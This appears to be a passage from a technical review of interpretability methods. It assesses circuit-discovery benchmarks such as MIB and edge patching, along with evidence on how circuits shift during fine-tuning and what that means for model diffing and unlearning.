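Exact edge patching shows more clearly that failure on a small model doesn't rule a method out. It measures the effect of each edge directly, so it should be at least as good as its approximations. On the planted circuit its AUROC was 0.28, well below random. But for name completion in GPT-2 it had the best score of any method on both measures, with a distance of 0.02 and a ratio of 2.30. It did much worse on the two Qwen tasks where Mueller and colleagues were able to run it, with distances of 0.49 and 0.36. They suggest its results were uneven because it is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests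 each edge alone.

An AUROC of 0.28 is also an odd failure, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72. The true edges may have had strong negative effects, which a signed ranking put at the bottom. The result is noisy too, since it comes from a single model, on which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

A high score on MIB means that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour under one type of ablation, and searches that used the same type had an advantage. The circuit could still be the wrong one, as the pairs of working circuits in GPT-2 showed. MIB also tests methods on one model at a time, so a high score doesn't show that a method can locate what fine-tuning changed.

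A second part of MIB, relevant to model diffing, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer among four choices. In Gemma-2, on the easier science questions, swapping that variable between prompts had the predicted effect 76% of the time when training fitted directions to the variable, 63% when it only selected neurons, and 54% when it selected sparse autoencoder features (all averaged over layers). The sparse autoencoder features were thus no better than raw neurons here, in a model not built to be simple. The InterpBench models could not have shown this. Gupta and colleagues left features out of their evaluation because each network does only one task and has too few features for superposition.

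### Circuits located before training

*Navigating by Old Maps* followed circuits through ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to study how long knowledge of a model's original circuit stays useful. Some methods for editing models or making them forget things locate the important components, freeze everything else and then train, so they rely on the circuit staying in those components.

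The components in this study are weight matrices, such as the query matrix of an attention head. Each edge between two components has an effect $I$, the size of the change in output when the researchers patch it. The distance a circuit has moved is

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{\text{edges}} \big\lvert I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}} \big\rvert,$$

rescaled to make tasks comparable. When all weights could change, the circuits moved on every task. On two pattern tasks and two factual ones, the attention part moved about two to three times as far as the MLP part. The paper concludes that skills, which it associates with attention, move easily during training, and that knowledge stored in MLPs mostly stays where it is. There is at least one exception, since on a task about gendered pronouns the MLP part moved slightly further.

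Much of this movement was unrelated to learning the task. For each of three tasks, the researchers also trained the model on 500 questions it already answered correctly. The attention part still moved about 60% as far, on average, as it did on three tasks where the model had started out badly. The researchers were training the model on a second task at the same time, but circuits also moved without one. This is a partial null control, and it suggests that a changed circuit is poor evidence that fine-tuning taught the model anything.

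Some of the distance may also come from the circuit search itself. The researchers extracted circuits from two random samples of the same data and compared their edge rankings. Before any training, the correlation was 0.78 for a set of biology questions and 0.63 for a task about repeating a pattern. Searching twice in an unchanged model therefore gives noticeably different rankings, so the distance between two such circuits would be a better baseline than zero.

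The most useful experiment compared three ways of training on arithmetic while trying to preserve performance on general science questions. The first updated all the weights, the second updated only 800 components chosen beforehand by circuit discovery, and the third updated 800 random components with the same balance of attention and MLP matrices. Training either the chosen or the random components gave better accuracy than training all the weights. With sets of 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 71% to 76% for the chosen ones and from 72% to 75% for the random ones. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, although without the random control it would have looked like a success for localisation.

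The paper argues that localisation seems to work in published unlearning studies because they mostly remove factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. Its own evidence for this is weak. The score for forgetting hazardous biology was 0.736 with chosen components and 0.716 with random ones, while the scores for the pattern task were 0.955 and 0.952. The gap is larger for biology, as predicted, but it is only 0.02.

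In a last variation, the researchers trained the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. This substantially improved performance on both arithmetic and the science questions. It is not a practical shortcut, because the full training has to be finished first, and it covers a single task. But it suggests that circuit discovery had found something real in each model, and that the earlier circuit was out of date.

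These results are consistent with the finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, because the distance grows when an edge becomes stronger, even if no component enters or leaves the circuit. But they do mean that patching scores from the base model can't replace scores from the fine-tuned one.

### Which conclusions transfer

Some failures result from how a method works, and these carry over fully to ordinary fine-tuning. Activation patching can't distinguish an edited component from an unedited one that passes the change along, and removal tests can miss duplicates. A testbed can't show how often these failures occur in a chat model, but there is no reason to expect the model's size to prevent them.

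Other failures are caused by properties of the testbed, such as tiny gradients or the extreme attention weights in compiled models. Researchers need to find the cause of such a failure before they can judge whether it would also occur in other models. For example, if plain attribution patching fails because some components are saturated, they can check for saturation in the model of interest by patching a sample of components exactly and comparing the results with attribution patching's estimates.

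Rankings of methods carry over roughly. In MIB, attribution patching on edges beat attribution patching on neurons both on the planted circuit and on average in the language models, but the order among the edge methods changed. The rankings from Chang and colleagues' two benchmarks matched in the same partial way. These results support choosing a method from the leading group, but not preferring one method within it.

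A method's accuracy on planted circuits and planted changes doesn't carry over to ordinary models, and it isn't a reliable upper limit on accuracy there. The Activation Difference Lens helped an agent name the topic for 91% of the organisms, but the same kind of analysis found almost nothing after chat training. Exact edge patching got the best score on GPT-2, although it had done worse than random on a planted circuit.

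Planted changes give the least support to the claim that fine-tuning makes small, local changes. Confining training to two layers can't show that unrestricted training would stay local, and in Dankers and Titov's experiments it did not. Narrow data can create a similar false impression even when no layers are frozen, because it encourages a single constant shift that broader data would discourage. The claim that old abilities survive fine-tuning has stronger support, because Jain and colleagues also saw them survive in language models that had learned from TinyStories in the ordinary way.

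Researchers still haven't measured how well a method finds a known change among the other changes made by real fine-tuning. They could, for example, mix a few hundred documents about an invented fact into the data for a chat-training run and let only one layer learn from those documents, while the rest of the data trains every layer. Dankers and Titov did something close to this on a small scale. A second run without the extra documents would be the null control. The planted change would then be as hard to see as an ordinary one, but the experimenters would know which layer had learned it.
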